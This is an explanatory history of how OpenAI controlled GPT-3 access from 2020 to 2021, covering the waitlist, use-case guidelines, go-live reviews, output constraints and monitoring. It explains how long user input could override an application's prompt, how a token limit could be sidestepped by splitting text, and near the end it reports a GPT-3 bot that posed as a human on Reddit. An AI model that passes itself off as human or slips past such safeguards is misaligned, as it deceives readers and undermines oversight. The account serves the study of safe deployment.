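# How OpenAI reviewed and approved GPT-3 applications, 2020 to 2021

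## Why OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an application process

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives. The AI company OpenAI described it in a research paper in May 2020 and began offering access the following month. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers instead of publishing it, let developers send text to it over the internet, and decided which developers could use it and for what purpose. Applicants joined a waitlist. Those admitted had to follow OpenAI's published rules and get its approval before their product could reach more than five people. OpenAI ended the waitlist in November 2021 and stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022.

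### What developers got

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model acquires in training. It had ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Given some text, GPT-3 computes which fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Many tasks can be written as text to continue, such as a sentence followed by its translation or a question followed by its answer. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets without retraining it for any of them. Instead, they put an instruction in the text, often with 10 to 100 worked examples. GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in one trivia test, ahead of models trained specially for it, but did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension. The result most relevant to misuse was that human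 judges had difficulty telling its news articles from ones that people had written.

Developers used GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API). Their software sent text, called a prompt, to OpenAI's servers and got back text, called a completion, but they never received a copy of the model. OpenAI measured both prompts and completions in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and charged by the token. It offered the model in several sizes, of which Davinci was the largest and Curie the second-largest. OpenAI listed the price of a million tokens as roughly $60 for Davinci and $6 for Curie on a form that developers later had to submit before launch.

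A request to GPT-3 could be very simple. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter on controlled ways of deploying AI, gives the example of a chatbot meant to answer only questions about mathematics. The developer writes a template with three sample questions and replies. The first question is about the long side of a triangle, with the answer that it is the hypotenuse, and the second is about whole numbers, also with its answer. The third is about the Democratic candidate in the 1996 US presidential election, and the reply is that the bot only answers questions about mathematics. The template ends in a blank, where the application inserts the user's question before sending the whole text as the prompt. The completion should follow the same pattern, with either an answer or a refusal. If the template, question and answer came to 100 tokens, the request would cost about 0.6 cents on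 Davinci and 0.06 cents on Curie.

That example does not change the model. A few lines of text turn a general text generator into a mathematics helper, and a few different lines would turn it into a spam writer. OpenAI therefore could not learn how a product used GPT-3 by examining the model, so someone had to review the product itself.

OpenAI also had reason to look at the product because it had done little to make the model itself safe. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI admitted that it had at first viewed GPT-3 as an internal research artifact and had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. Some of the protection therefore had to come from outside the model, including from a free content filter, a separate classifier that labelled text safe, sensitive or unsafe. An OpenAI employee wrote in *How does the content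 filter work?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, that the filter erred on the side of caution. Code that a developer posted in another thread, *Content-Filter JS code*, describes "unsafe" text as profane, hateful or unfit for a workplace, or as portraying groups of people in a harmful way.

### The GPT-2 precedent

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor to GPT-3, but withheld the full model for fear of malicious uses. It released progressively larger versions that year: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Dale, *GPT-3*, 2020). This "staged release", as OpenAI called it, gave the company and its partners time to analyse risks and benefits before each larger version came out (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). Some critics called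 the withholding a publicity stunt, and others complained that scientists without large budgets could not replicate the work.

When OpenAI released the last stage of GPT-2, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That evidence was limited because people who download a model run it on their own machines, where OpenAI can't observe them. The company relied largely on finding public discussions of misuse and on its partners' tests. One partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. In August 2019, it had expected staged release, combined with sharing models with selected partners, to be a key foundation for publishing powerful models responsibly. Ten months later, it took a different course with GPT-3.

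### The launch of June 2020

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened the API as a private beta, a test version for a limited set of users. It was free for two months and open only to "qualified customers", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. In its launch post OpenAI (2020) named the first partners as the search software company Algolia, the study site Quizlet, the discussion site Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. VentureBeat also lists the companion chatbot Replika and the legal technology company Casetext, among others. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, adds Latitude, the maker of the text game AI Dungeon. Replika and Latitude stand out because free-form conversation and storytelling come close to the open-ended generation that OpenAI, by September, was describing as especially susceptible to misuse.

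The press noticed that OpenAI's tone had changed since 2019. Hern (2020), in *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, described the product as a rentable version of a tool that OpenAI had once thought too dangerous to release. But the warning had been about GPT-2, which anyone could download by then. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, and this time OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the model for download.

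OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access through an API instead of publishing the model. The income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few besides big companies could have used a published copy, whereas an API would let small firms use them too. (VentureBeat put GPT-3's memory requirement at over 350 gigabytes.) An API would also make it easier to respond to misuse. Because OpenAI could not predict what people would build, it thought it safer to start with few users and broaden access over time than to release "an open source model where access cannot be adjusted".

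The cost of running GPT-3 explains why a hosted service was useful to small firms, but not why OpenAI withheld the model itself. The company could have run the service and also published the model, leaving universities and rival cloud companies to run their own copies if they could afford to. Concern about revenue does explain the decision, because those rivals could have undercut OpenAI's price, and so does concern about misuse. It is hard to tell from outside how much each counted. Shevlane, who favours deploying models this way, thinks that both commercial motives and worry about harms such as mass-produced disinformation played a part. The commercial motive became clearer in September 2020, when OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services (OpenAI, 2020).

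### Why hosted access can be withdrawn

The misuse argument depends on the difference between publishing a model's weights and hosting the model on the developer's own servers. The weights are the file that holds the model's learned parameters, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Once a developer publishes that file, anyone can copy it, pass it on, or retrain the model to remove any safeguards, and the developer cannot undo the release. Users of a hosted model never have the file. They send each request to the developer's servers under a customer's account, and the developer can refuse the next one. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can also watch how customers use the model and change the rules as it learns, which it cannot do when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

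Being able to reverse a release decision is valuable to a developer that does not yet know how harmful its model is, and OpenAI said it was in this position. A developer that knew its model was harmless could publish it with no loss of safety, and one that knew its model was disastrous would not offer it in any form. A company that hosts a model first can also publish the weights later, but it cannot take the weights back once they are published.

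A later case gives the argument some support. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, two successors of GPT-3. If the hackers had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. The case shows that a host can cut off users it catches, but not how many it fails to catch or whether those it cuts off move to another model.

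Hosting also protects nothing once the weights get out. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, which its developer first offered as a hosted model, planning to release the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days. Shevlane also addresses the political objection that hosting concentrates power in the developer, who may have a commercial interest in the decisions and need not account for them to anyone. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access. That is a reasonable answer about what could be set up, but in the case of GPT-3, OpenAI wrote the rules, judged the applications and collected the fees.

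### From vetting customers to reviewing products

Being able to withdraw access is a reason to host a model, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would require approval before a product launches. At first, OpenAI did not announce any such requirement. In the July 2020 version of its launch post, OpenAI (2020) said it had "individually vetted" its users and promised to terminate access for harmful uses, such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). By 18 September, it had revised the post to say that applications had to pass a mandatory "production review" before going live, and that it would also cut off applications with too few guardrails against misuse by their end users.

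The mention of end users probably explains the change. OpenAI could learn little about a product's thousands of potential users by vetting its developer, and people could abuse a product built by a well-meaning company. OpenAI could still cut off access after launch, but only once the harm had begun, and innocent users would lose the product too. A review before launch could catch a bad design while almost nobody was using it. The threshold for review was low. Packt's *Going live*, a guide for developers, defines a live application as one that serves the API's output to more than five people, including colleagues, and warns that developers who launch without approval could lose their access immediately.

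At the end of 2020, Dale praised OpenAI's caution but wondered how workable the process would remain as applications multiplied and the ethical questions became less clear. He expected problems similar to those Facebook and Twitter had with content moderation.

By then, OpenAI's controls amounted to four gates. The dates below come from OpenAI's launch post, the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), and the announcement in which OpenAI (2021) ended the waitlist.

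| Gate | What OpenAI checked | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | Who the applicant was and what they wanted the API for | 11 June 2020 | 18 November 2021, for developers in supported countries |
| Use case guidelines | Whether OpenAI would support the purpose of the application | By 18 September 2020; first logged revision 26 February 2021 | Became "usage guidelines" on 15 November 2021 and part of the usage policies on 15 February 2023; those policies still apply |
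| Go-live review | How open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how its developer would limit misuse | By 18 September 2020 | Wait for approval ended 25 October 2022; registration of applications ended 9 November 2022 |
| Monitoring after launch | Whether actual use kept to the rules | June 2020, as a power to cut off harmful uses | Still in force |

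## The waitlist and who got access

OpenAI began inviting people from the waitlist in the weeks after the launch, according to Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a roundup of what early users had built. One early user made a tool that turned a description of a web page into working code. Demos like this spread on Twitter, and many other developers wanted to try the model.

### What the form asked

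Developers applied through a short online form. Flowrite (2020), a startup that makes an email-writing tool, quoted the main question in its account of applying. OpenAI asked applicants to briefly describe how they might use the API, or their current product if they weren't sure. It also invited first thoughts on the "potential benefits or risks" of the use case. Flowrite answered in roughly 200 words.

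The wording of the application form seems to have changed over time. Rubaiyat Farhan of the marketing software company Markopolo.ai (*How Did We Get Private Beta Access in GPT-3 Within 1 Day*) says the core question was about ideas the applicant was excited to build. The developer Harish Garg (*How to get access to OpenAI GPT-3 API*) describes fields for a name and email address, and a choice of options that included building a new product and adding GPT-3 to an existing one. Some fields were optional, and researchers had a separate form.

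OpenAI mainly learned from all this who the applicants were and what they intended. None of the three applicants mentions having to show a prototype, and few applicants could have built one on GPT-3, since they were still asking for access. Garg told his readers they wouldn't have to build the idea they described. He thought OpenAI used the answer to see whether an applicant had given the matter any thought.

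According to Garg, someone at OpenAI then read the form and decided whether to grant access. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) also describes OpenAI reviewing developers before they could experiment. Educative's programming course *Accessing the OpenAI API* adds that the company admitted developers in batches. OpenAI published no criteria for these decisions or admission rate.

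### What an admitted developer could do

Most people probably started with the Playground, a web page where they could use GPT-3 without writing code. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on interviews with OpenAI employees, describes how it worked. Users typed a prompt into a box, clicked a button and read the completion. They could choose the size of the model, the length of the output and the temperature, which controlled how often the model picked less likely words. The page could also colour each word to show how likely the model had rated it. To build a product, developers had to use the API itself.

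Sahar Mor, an engineer in San Francisco, went through both stages with AirPaper, a service that extracts data from documents. *Early Experience with GPT-3 Large Language Model Points to Uncertainty* (Desmond, 2021) reports that Mor began in the Playground to find out whether GPT-3 could do the task. Once he had a working prompt template, he moved it into his own code, which converted each document into text GPT-3 could handle and sent it to the API. He then tested the system further and adjusted the settings before deploying it.

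Developers who got off the waitlist could only experiment and build prototypes until the go-live review, which made it less risky for OpenAI to admit someone with a half-formed idea. OpenAI said in September 2020 that it limited access to "approved customers and use cases", and it used the waitlist mostly to approve the customers.

### How many people applied

OpenAI gave only round numbers. In August 2020 it told ZDNet (*What is GPT-3*, 2020) that it had received "tens of thousands of applications for API access" and that the waitlist might be long. It described the users at that point as a small number of developers who had each submitted an idea for a product. It said the test phase would not end "anytime soon".

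On 18 September, OpenAI again wrote of tens of thousands of applicants, this time in a passage about its programme for academics. It was probably repeating the figure for the whole waitlist that it had given ZDNet a few weeks earlier, although the passage, taken literally, would mean that tens of thousands of researchers had applied to the academic programme alone.

By 25 March 2021, OpenAI counted tens of thousands of developers using the API. These figures don't give an admission rate, because "tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 or 90,000, and people kept applying in the seven months between the first figure and the last. OpenAI might have admitted most applicants or only a minority. But it hadn't cleared the queue. Mor said that some developers who applied in late June 2020 were still waiting for a response in mid-March 2021.

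OpenAI also counted just over 300 applications built on GPT-3 that March. Even with only 20,000 developers, that is about 15 applications per thousand developers. Most of the people OpenAI admitted were therefore experimenting, or building something they had not launched and might never launch.

### Access for academics

Academics could apply to a separate programme that gave them free use of the API. The application form, which Shevlane quotes, listed five research areas: fairness and representation, robustness, model exploration, interdisciplinary research and the potential for misuse. Applicants could suggest others. In September 2020 OpenAI said it was starting with "a very limited number of researchers" and already had results from partners at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

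For the time being, OpenAI gave priority to research on fairness and representation, such as whether a model portrays some groups of people worse than others. The work was useful to OpenAI, which acknowledged in the same post that its models were biased and that the bias would show in the text they generated.

About four months after the launch, an OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron told him that the programme had reached more than 15 universities. Some professors were each responsible for ten investigators on ten different projects. OpenAI left much of the choice of research to these professors, so in effect it vetted them and relied on them to vet the rest. Shevlane notes that far more academics had joined by then than had taken part in the equivalent programme for GPT-2. He attributes this partly to hosting, which required less trust in the researchers.

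Several papers from the waitlist period show what researchers could do with this access, although it isn't clear which researchers got it through the academic programme. Shevlane's examples include a study by Abid, Farooqi and Zou, who found an anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, and one by Hendrycks and colleagues, who tested it on high-school mathematics. Both groups needed only to send prompts and study the completions. The API did not let researchers examine the computations inside the model or alter its weights directly. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that this limit mattered less than it seemed, because researchers who wanted to do that kind of work could still learn a great deal from smaller models.

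The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who were critical of GPT-3, wrote in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* that OpenAI "refused to give us access", so Douglas Summers-Stay ran their 157 tests for them in August 2020. In The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3*, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, worried that OpenAI had become a gatekeeper and asked what principles it would use to decide who could use the model. OpenAI's general explanation was that it was being "judicious about access" while it learned what its models could do, and that the academic programme was only starting. That is a fair reason for admitting few researchers, but it doesn't explain why the company being studied should choose them. One refusal is also weak evidence that OpenAI was keeping critics out, since many other people were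 waiting.

### How some applicants got in

Outsiders know about selection from anecdotes, mostly by people who got access and wanted to tell others how. Flowrite's founders decided that the form alone "was not going to do the job". They had seen on Twitter that people could speed up their applications by emailing Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, so they wrote to him and several of his colleagues. They also took a picture of themselves with a flipchart on which they had drawn "some love" for OpenAI. They got access five days after applying and launched their product five weeks later.

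Desmond reports that Ashar Jamil, who runs a search marketing company in Australia, filled in the form, waited a week and lost patience. He then bought a domain name for his project, designed a demo page with a small animation, and tweeted a video in which he tagged OpenAI's chairman. Ten minutes later the chairman asked for his email address, and Jamil got access.

Garg doesn't mention contacting anyone. He applied in July 2020 without success, applied again in January and got in the next day. He advised others to use an email address at their own domain, which he had found worked better than a free one for him and for people he had spoken to.

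Contacting OpenAI's staff seems to have helped. Farhan emailed Brockman and another employee and had access within a day. Shevlane got access after asking somebody at OpenAI for an interview, and he saw a researcher complain on Twitter about not having access, then thank the chief technology officer for it a day later. But people who wrote to OpenAI and heard nothing had less reason to publish a guide. Louis Bouchard had not got in when he published *Can GPT-3 Really Help You and Your Company*, which says he contacted OpenAI directly and received a reply, though not the one he had hoped for. Garg's quick admission may also owe less to his second application than to its date, if OpenAI was letting in more people by January.

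The applicants disagreed about what OpenAI was looking for. Bouchard believed it wanted serious commercial uses. Flowrite's founders guessed it wanted some mix of future revenue, benefit to society and help in improving the API. Farhan thought applicants didn't need market potential, because individuals with an unusual idea they cared about were getting in too. All of them were inferring a policy from a few cases, and quite possibly OpenAI had no fixed policy. An employee who read a persuasive email could have moved its sender up the list without applying any rule.

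The shortcut favoured people who knew whom to write to or had time to make a video, even if every applicant OpenAI admitted this way was suitable. A developer named Stuart complained about this on OpenAI's forum after waiting, by his account, about eight months (Stuart, in *Broken Waitlist with GPT-3 needs Discussing*). He wanted everybody to have the same access, with no way to skip the queue. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that the company did its best to provide "a fair and unbiased approach to the waitlist", but did not address the emails.

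### What a check on the person could catch

Reviewers could use these forms to reject applicants who described a harmful purpose or clearly didn't know what they wanted. Asking about risks would also have prompted some applicants to think about them for the first time. A commenter on *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days* (2020), a forum thread about Flowrite's post, thought the delay was reasonable because OpenAI was weeding out bad actors, even though it meant a longer wait for some genuine people "without massive ambitions".

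However, the form would have done little to stop a determined bad actor. Anyone could describe a harmless product in 200 words, and a domain name costs a few dollars. OpenAI seems to have been impressed by signs that an applicant was serious about using GPT-3, such as enthusiasm and a well-presented idea, but a serious spammer could produce these too. Honest applicants were also hard to judge, because many had not yet discovered what the model could do and might eventually build a product very different from the one they had described.

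OpenAI could not be sure that the person using an account was the person it had approved. Stuart had found a seller on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, offering GPT-3 access for $395. The seller had reviews from buyers, who had gained access without filling in the form. The reply on the forum called this "completely unacceptable" and a violation of the terms of use, but added that such incidents might happen from time to time with tens of thousands of people on the API.

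Mistakenly admitting someone from the waitlist usually mattered little, because developers still had to pass the go-live review. But someone who wanted only GPT-3's text, such as a propagandist, could generate it in the Playground and paste it elsewhere without ever having an application for OpenAI to review. If nobody spotted that person on the waitlist, OpenAI would have to catch them by monitoring their use of the model.

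## The use case guidelines and the test of open-endedness

To pass the go-live review, a product had to fit OpenAI's use case guidelines. OpenAI has since replaced that document, so the 2021 rules below are reconstructed from its changelog, a developer's handbook published that August, and forum posts that quote the guidelines.

### Three tiers of use

OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into three groups, and Shevlane gives an example of each. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It disallowed others, such as spam. It judged the rest case by case, based on the sensitivity of the subject and other considerations. Shevlane's example of this last group is writing social media posts, although OpenAI ruled out generators of tweets and Instagram posts.

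OpenAI called the safest group "almost-always approvable". In *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, Tingiris (2021) describes an app called GPT Answers, which answers questions only from a file of answers that the developer supplies. He thought the app belonged in this group because it had a very limited scope and gave no open-ended responses. He warned that this didn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI judged every app individually. Developers could still use the tiers to estimate their chances before spending much time on a product.

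OpenAI could disallow an application for how it presented itself as well as for its purpose. In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Harish asked whether a developer could tell users only that a product used "AI". He was told that developers did not have to mention OpenAI or GPT-3, but that the guidelines disallowed applications that misled users into believing a human was responding. OpenAI might therefore approve a customer service tool named "automated assistant", but would disallow it if it signed its messages as an invented employee.

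A later version of the guidelines, from about August 2022, disallowed many fields. A developer who quoted it in the forum thread *Questions on Usage Guidelines* listed payday lending, gambling, weapons development, deepfakes and academic dishonesty, among others, and asked whether a tool that summarised paragraphs of scientific papers would count as academic dishonesty.

Developers had the most to negotiate in the case-by-case group. Normand, in *AI Against Humanity*, described a site that used GPT-3 to fill in the blanks on cards from Cards Against Humanity, a deliberately offensive party game. Someone replying for OpenAI thought the site was unlikely to be approved unless it was "pretty restricted". It would have to exclude slurs and jokes that stoked political tensions, but slapstick violence was probably fine if it did not target particular groups. Generating the cards in advance would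 also help, because Normand could remove the worst ones before anybody saw them. Normand came back with two sample cards, but the content filter had marked both unsafe. OpenAI still did not refuse, and suggested that Normand write a policy on which jokes to allow and submit about 100 examples that followed it. Normand decided to look for another idea and proposed a crossword solver.

Developers also found it hard to judge their chances of approval. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, jkane asked whether anyone had published a request that OpenAI had approved. Another developer in the thread supported the idea, saying nobody knew whether OpenAI was likely to approve a grey-area application once it had looked at it, or highly unlikely to do so without an extremely good defence.

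### What OpenAI meant by safety

An OpenAI employee confirmed to jkane that the main purpose of the review was to make sure products were safe, and that how original or compelling they were mattered less. Tingiris quotes the company's definition of safety, which begins "Freedom from conditions that can cause physical, psychological, or social harm to people" and lists harms including death, injury, illness, distress and misinformation.

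By this definition, a product could be unsafe even if its developer and all its users meant well. The definition also covers harm to people who never use the product, such as readers of a fake news story. The word "social" matters because misinformation may harm a whole population while doing little to any one reader.

A reply in the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* quotes more concrete examples from OpenAI's documentation. They include a wrong answer to someone who asks whether they are having a medical emergency, and text that encourages self-harm or gambling, turns users against groups of people, or incites violence. The documentation also mentions physical damage, in case a developer connected GPT-3 to machinery. Most of these are failures of the model that could harm a well-meaning user. The excerpt covers deliberate abuse mainly through a ban on using the API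 to spread misleading information on purpose.

The definition was too broad to settle many cases by itself, since almost any text could distress somebody. A developer in the same thread argued that harm depends on context, and that a game character who gives false information affects nobody in the real world. That is a good argument about false information, but a weaker one about encouragement of self-harm, which could affect a vulnerable player even if it came from a fictional character.

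### Open-ended and constrained applications

In its FAQ of 18 September 2020, OpenAI wrote that a key factor in approving a use was how open-ended or constrained the application was. It described open-ended applications as ones that allow "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts" and considered them especially susceptible to misuse.

Each feature in that description makes abuse easier. Arbitrary prompts let users choose the task, and customisable text lets them tailor the result to a particular victim or cause. If they can also generate large amounts of text without friction, they can do this thousands of times. The Playground offered most of this to anyone with access. An application that passed its users' text to GPT-3 and displayed the completion would have given the public the access that OpenAI was giving only to people from the waitlist.

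The 2022 version of the guidelines stated explicitly that developers should not give end users a "Playground-like interface" in which they chose the general goal of the prompt. The developer in *Questions on Usage Guidelines* applied this rule to a writing tool. Users could not type "Write a title for a blog post about artificial intelligence". They would have to enter only "artificial intelligence", and the application would add the rest. GPT-3 would receive the same prompt either way, but if users could type whole instructions, they could also request a phishing email. They could type that request into the narrower box too, but the application would put it inside a request for a blog title, so it would be less likely to work.

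Constrained applications are also easier to check. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, records the argument that nobody can anticipate everything GPT-3 might do, because it accepts arbitrary inputs. A reviewer who tries 50 questions on a mathematics chatbot gets a fair idea of how it behaves. The same number of prompts would reveal much less about an application that writes whatever its users ask for. Reviewers couldn't know what future users would intend, but they could find out how much text an application accepted and what it did with that text.

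A constrained application can still be dangerous. A chatbot that only recommended doses of medicine would be very narrow, but a wrong answer could kill someone. OpenAI's reviewers therefore asked how risky an application was as well as how open-ended it was. Open-endedness mainly measured how easily users could use a product for purposes its developer had not planned.

### The seven constraints

OpenAI named seven constraints that could make generating text safer. It did not explain them in the FAQ, but it is fairly easy to work out what each would prevent.

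A **human in the loop** reads each completion before it has any effect, such as a support agent who checks a drafted reply before sending it to a customer. This stops the model's mistakes from reaching people they could harm, and it limits output to the speed at which a person can read. It does little to stop users who want to spread lies if they do the checking themselves.

A developer might limit who can use an application, for example to a company's own staff or to customers with verified identities. This keeps out anonymous users and makes it harder for someone who has lost access to return under another name.

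In **post-processing**, the developer's own code checks or changes the completion before the user sees it. It might delete everything after the first sentence or reject any answer that isn't on a fixed list. This keeps the application from showing users kinds of text it wasn't meant to produce.

Content filtering uses a classifier to identify harmful text so that the application can block it. OpenAI's filter could miss a politely worded falsehood. In March 2021, OpenAI acknowledged that the filter's cautious setting made it flag harmless text more often.

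**Length limits.** Limiting the input leaves users less room for their own instructions, and limiting the output makes the application of little use to someone who wants whole fake news articles.

**Active monitoring** means that the developer watches how people use the application and can stop those who abuse it. This can reveal patterns that don't show up in a single request, such as one user generating hundreds of versions of the same product review. But it can't prevent the first harmful text. Shevlane points out that OpenAI could also monitor the prompts it received and notice if a developer was making a chatbot more open-ended than promised.

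The mathematics chatbot is an example of a limit on topic. Its template is meant to stop people from using a homework helper as a free general-purpose text generator. Shevlane describes it as a "hope" that the model will generalise from the sample questions, and an unusual question could still get an answer.

None of these measures is enough alone, because some mainly catch the model's mistakes and others mainly hinder abusive users. By March 2021, OpenAI was saying publicly that it required developers to adopt safety measures before launch, such as rate limits, user verification and human review. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can make in a given time, were not among the seven constraints.

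### The 150-token limit on summarisers

OpenAI also turned its general ideas into numerical rules. *ASR Output Punctuation and Summarization*, a forum thread, quotes guidelines under which OpenAI generally did not approve summarisers that let users submit any content. It sometimes approved those that accepted at most a paragraph, or 150 tokens, and used the content filter to exclude unsafe text.

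OpenAI probably limited how much text users could submit to a summariser because a longer input would give them more room to instruct GPT-3 to do something else, although the rule as quoted does not include a reason. GPT-3 receives the user's passage and the application's request for a summary as one continuous piece of text. If the "passage" is really a set of instructions with worked examples, GPT-3 may follow them. A detailed prompt could fit in 1,500 tokens, but 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words, leaves much less room.

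The limit excluded many ordinary products, since people speak 110 words in less than a minute. The developer who started that thread wanted to summarise transcripts of business meetings, lectures and podcasts. They proposed replacing the limit with a classifier that would check that a transcript really came from, say, a lecture, so that the application could accept longer texts.

In another forum thread, *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked whether the 150-token limit applied to everything a user submitted or only to the input for each API call. After another user replied, the developer understood that OpenAI might approve an application that summarised a 600-token text in four calls.

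If that was correct, the rule set no limit on how much text a user could have summarised. If GPT-3 reduces each 150-token piece to a quarter of its length, about 37 tokens, four summaries come to just under 150 tokens, and a fifth call can merge them without breaking the limit. A text of 2,400 tokens needs 16 calls to summarise the pieces, four to merge the summaries and one to finish, or 21 in total. A text of 9,600 tokens, roughly a transcript of a 50-minute meeting, needs 85 calls, which would cost about a dollar on Davinci at the prices on OpenAI's review form.

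The summary would probably be worse than one written from the full text, because GPT-3 would process each piece separately. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, including the completion, so developers had to split long documents anyway, and doing so was not necessarily an attempt to get around the rules.

Whether the four calls defeated the rule depends on its purpose. If OpenAI wanted to stop users from inserting long prompts, splitting the text does little harm, because each request still contains no more than 150 of the user's tokens. If OpenAI wanted to limit how much text each user could process, it would need a rate limit, because an application that accepts 150 tokens every ten seconds can take in 54,000 tokens an hour from one user without breaking the per-request limit.

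OpenAI may not have counted tokens the way the developer hoped. On the form that developers submitted for review, OpenAI told them to count only the characters that "the end user provides" and to leave out any text the application added to the prompt (OpenAI). By that measure, a user who pastes in 600 tokens has provided 600 tokens, however many calls the application then makes.

A developer in the thread that jkane started had noticed another possible loophole. The API could answer questions about documents uploaded in advance, so a user could upload a long text and ask a question that amounted to a request for a summary. The developer did not know whether OpenAI would count the document as user input.

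### The revisions of March and August 2021

On 12 March 2021 OpenAI added "detailed case-by-case requirements" to the guidelines and made small changes to their wording and order, according to its published changelog. Developers in the middle group could then read some of the conditions for approval before they built anything. The 150-token limit is the kind of condition this revision added, though OpenAI may have introduced it at another time.

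With detailed requirements, different reviewers could reach the same decision about similar products, and developers could design products to meet them. But an exact number also encourages people to look for ways around it, as the question about the four calls shows. A general question such as "How open-ended is this application?" is harder to get around, but a reviewer's answer to it is also harder to predict.

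The 4 August 2021 revision added information about code generation. That month OpenAI began offering Codex, a model that writes code, to outside developers. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had initially focused its guidelines on the risks it anticipated, such as political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex.

Constraints designed for prose do not work as well for code. A strict length limit makes it hard to generate a convincing news article, but a single line of code can delete all the files on a computer. Running code can also do damage even if nobody reads it. The version of the guidelines quoted in *Questions on Usage Guidelines* told developers not to permit "automated execution of model-generated code". OpenAI may have added this rule in August 2021 or later. It requires a person to intervene between the model writing a program and a computer running it. The developer who quoted the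 rule seems to have misunderstood it, and asked whether it meant that users couldn't train their own models.

Each revision could also affect products that developers were still building. OpenAI had said in September 2020 that it would keep refining the categories of use it supported, partly so that it could approve a broader range of applications. But the developer who started *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* complained that the changes seemed arbitrary and said that an application their team was halfway through building was no longer allowed.

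## Restricted uses: social media text, long articles and open-ended chat

OpenAI was especially strict about three uses of GPT-3: social media text, long articles and open-ended chatbots. GPT-3 was good at all three because it worked by continuing text, whether a conversation or an essay, and many developers wanted to sell such products. OpenAI worried mainly about readers of posts and articles who would never know where the text had come from, and about the people using the chatbots.

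### Tweets, captions and influence operations

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion by people who hide their identities, often behind fake accounts. OpenAI was concerned about such operations well before GPT-3. In its 2020 FAQ, it gave disinformation as an example of the malicious use it had feared from GPT-2. It later wrote that it had paid "particular attention" to AI systems that could help with influence operations.

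GPT-3 made social media posts very cheap to write. A tweet has at most 280 characters, or about 70 tokens. At the prices on OpenAI's review form, generating one from a 100-token prompt would cost about a cent on Davinci and a tenth of a cent on Curie, a smaller model. Ten thousand tweets would cost about $100 on Davinci and $10 on Curie. A person writing one every two minutes would need more than 300 hours to write that many, or about two months of full-time work.

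Varied wording may matter more than low price. A website can easily detect and delete 10,000 copies of one sentence, but 10,000 differently worded versions look more like the opinions of 10,000 people. Variety would also help spammers, who can profit from very few replies if each message costs almost nothing and gets past the filters.

Besides text, though, an influence operation needs accounts that don't get banned and an audience that reads them, and GPT-3 supplies neither. OpenAI was restricting the part it controlled, the text generated with GPT-3, without knowing how much this would hinder influence operations.

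On 26 February 2021, in the first revision listed in its changelog, OpenAI "clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". The word "clarified" suggests that OpenAI already considered these products off limits and that some developers hadn't realised. OpenAI logged no exception for harmless customers. A tool that wrote Instagram captions for bakeries would probably have been used mostly by bakers, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the tool whether propagandists would also use it later.

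### The Reddit bot

Someone had already used GPT-3 to post on Reddit without telling readers. According to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), an account called thegentlemetre spent more than a week answering questions on AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million users. It posted about once a minute, presumably in bursts, since The Next Web reported hundreds of posts and a post every minute for a week would come to about 10,000. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* adds that the account also posted on AskScience.

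Many of the answers were harmless, such as a popular story about a colony of people living in elevator shafts. Gizmodo quotes another in which the Illuminati have controlled humanity since the beginning of time. When somebody asked formerly suicidal people for advice, the bot wrote that its parents, teachers and friends had kept it alive. That answer got 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies.

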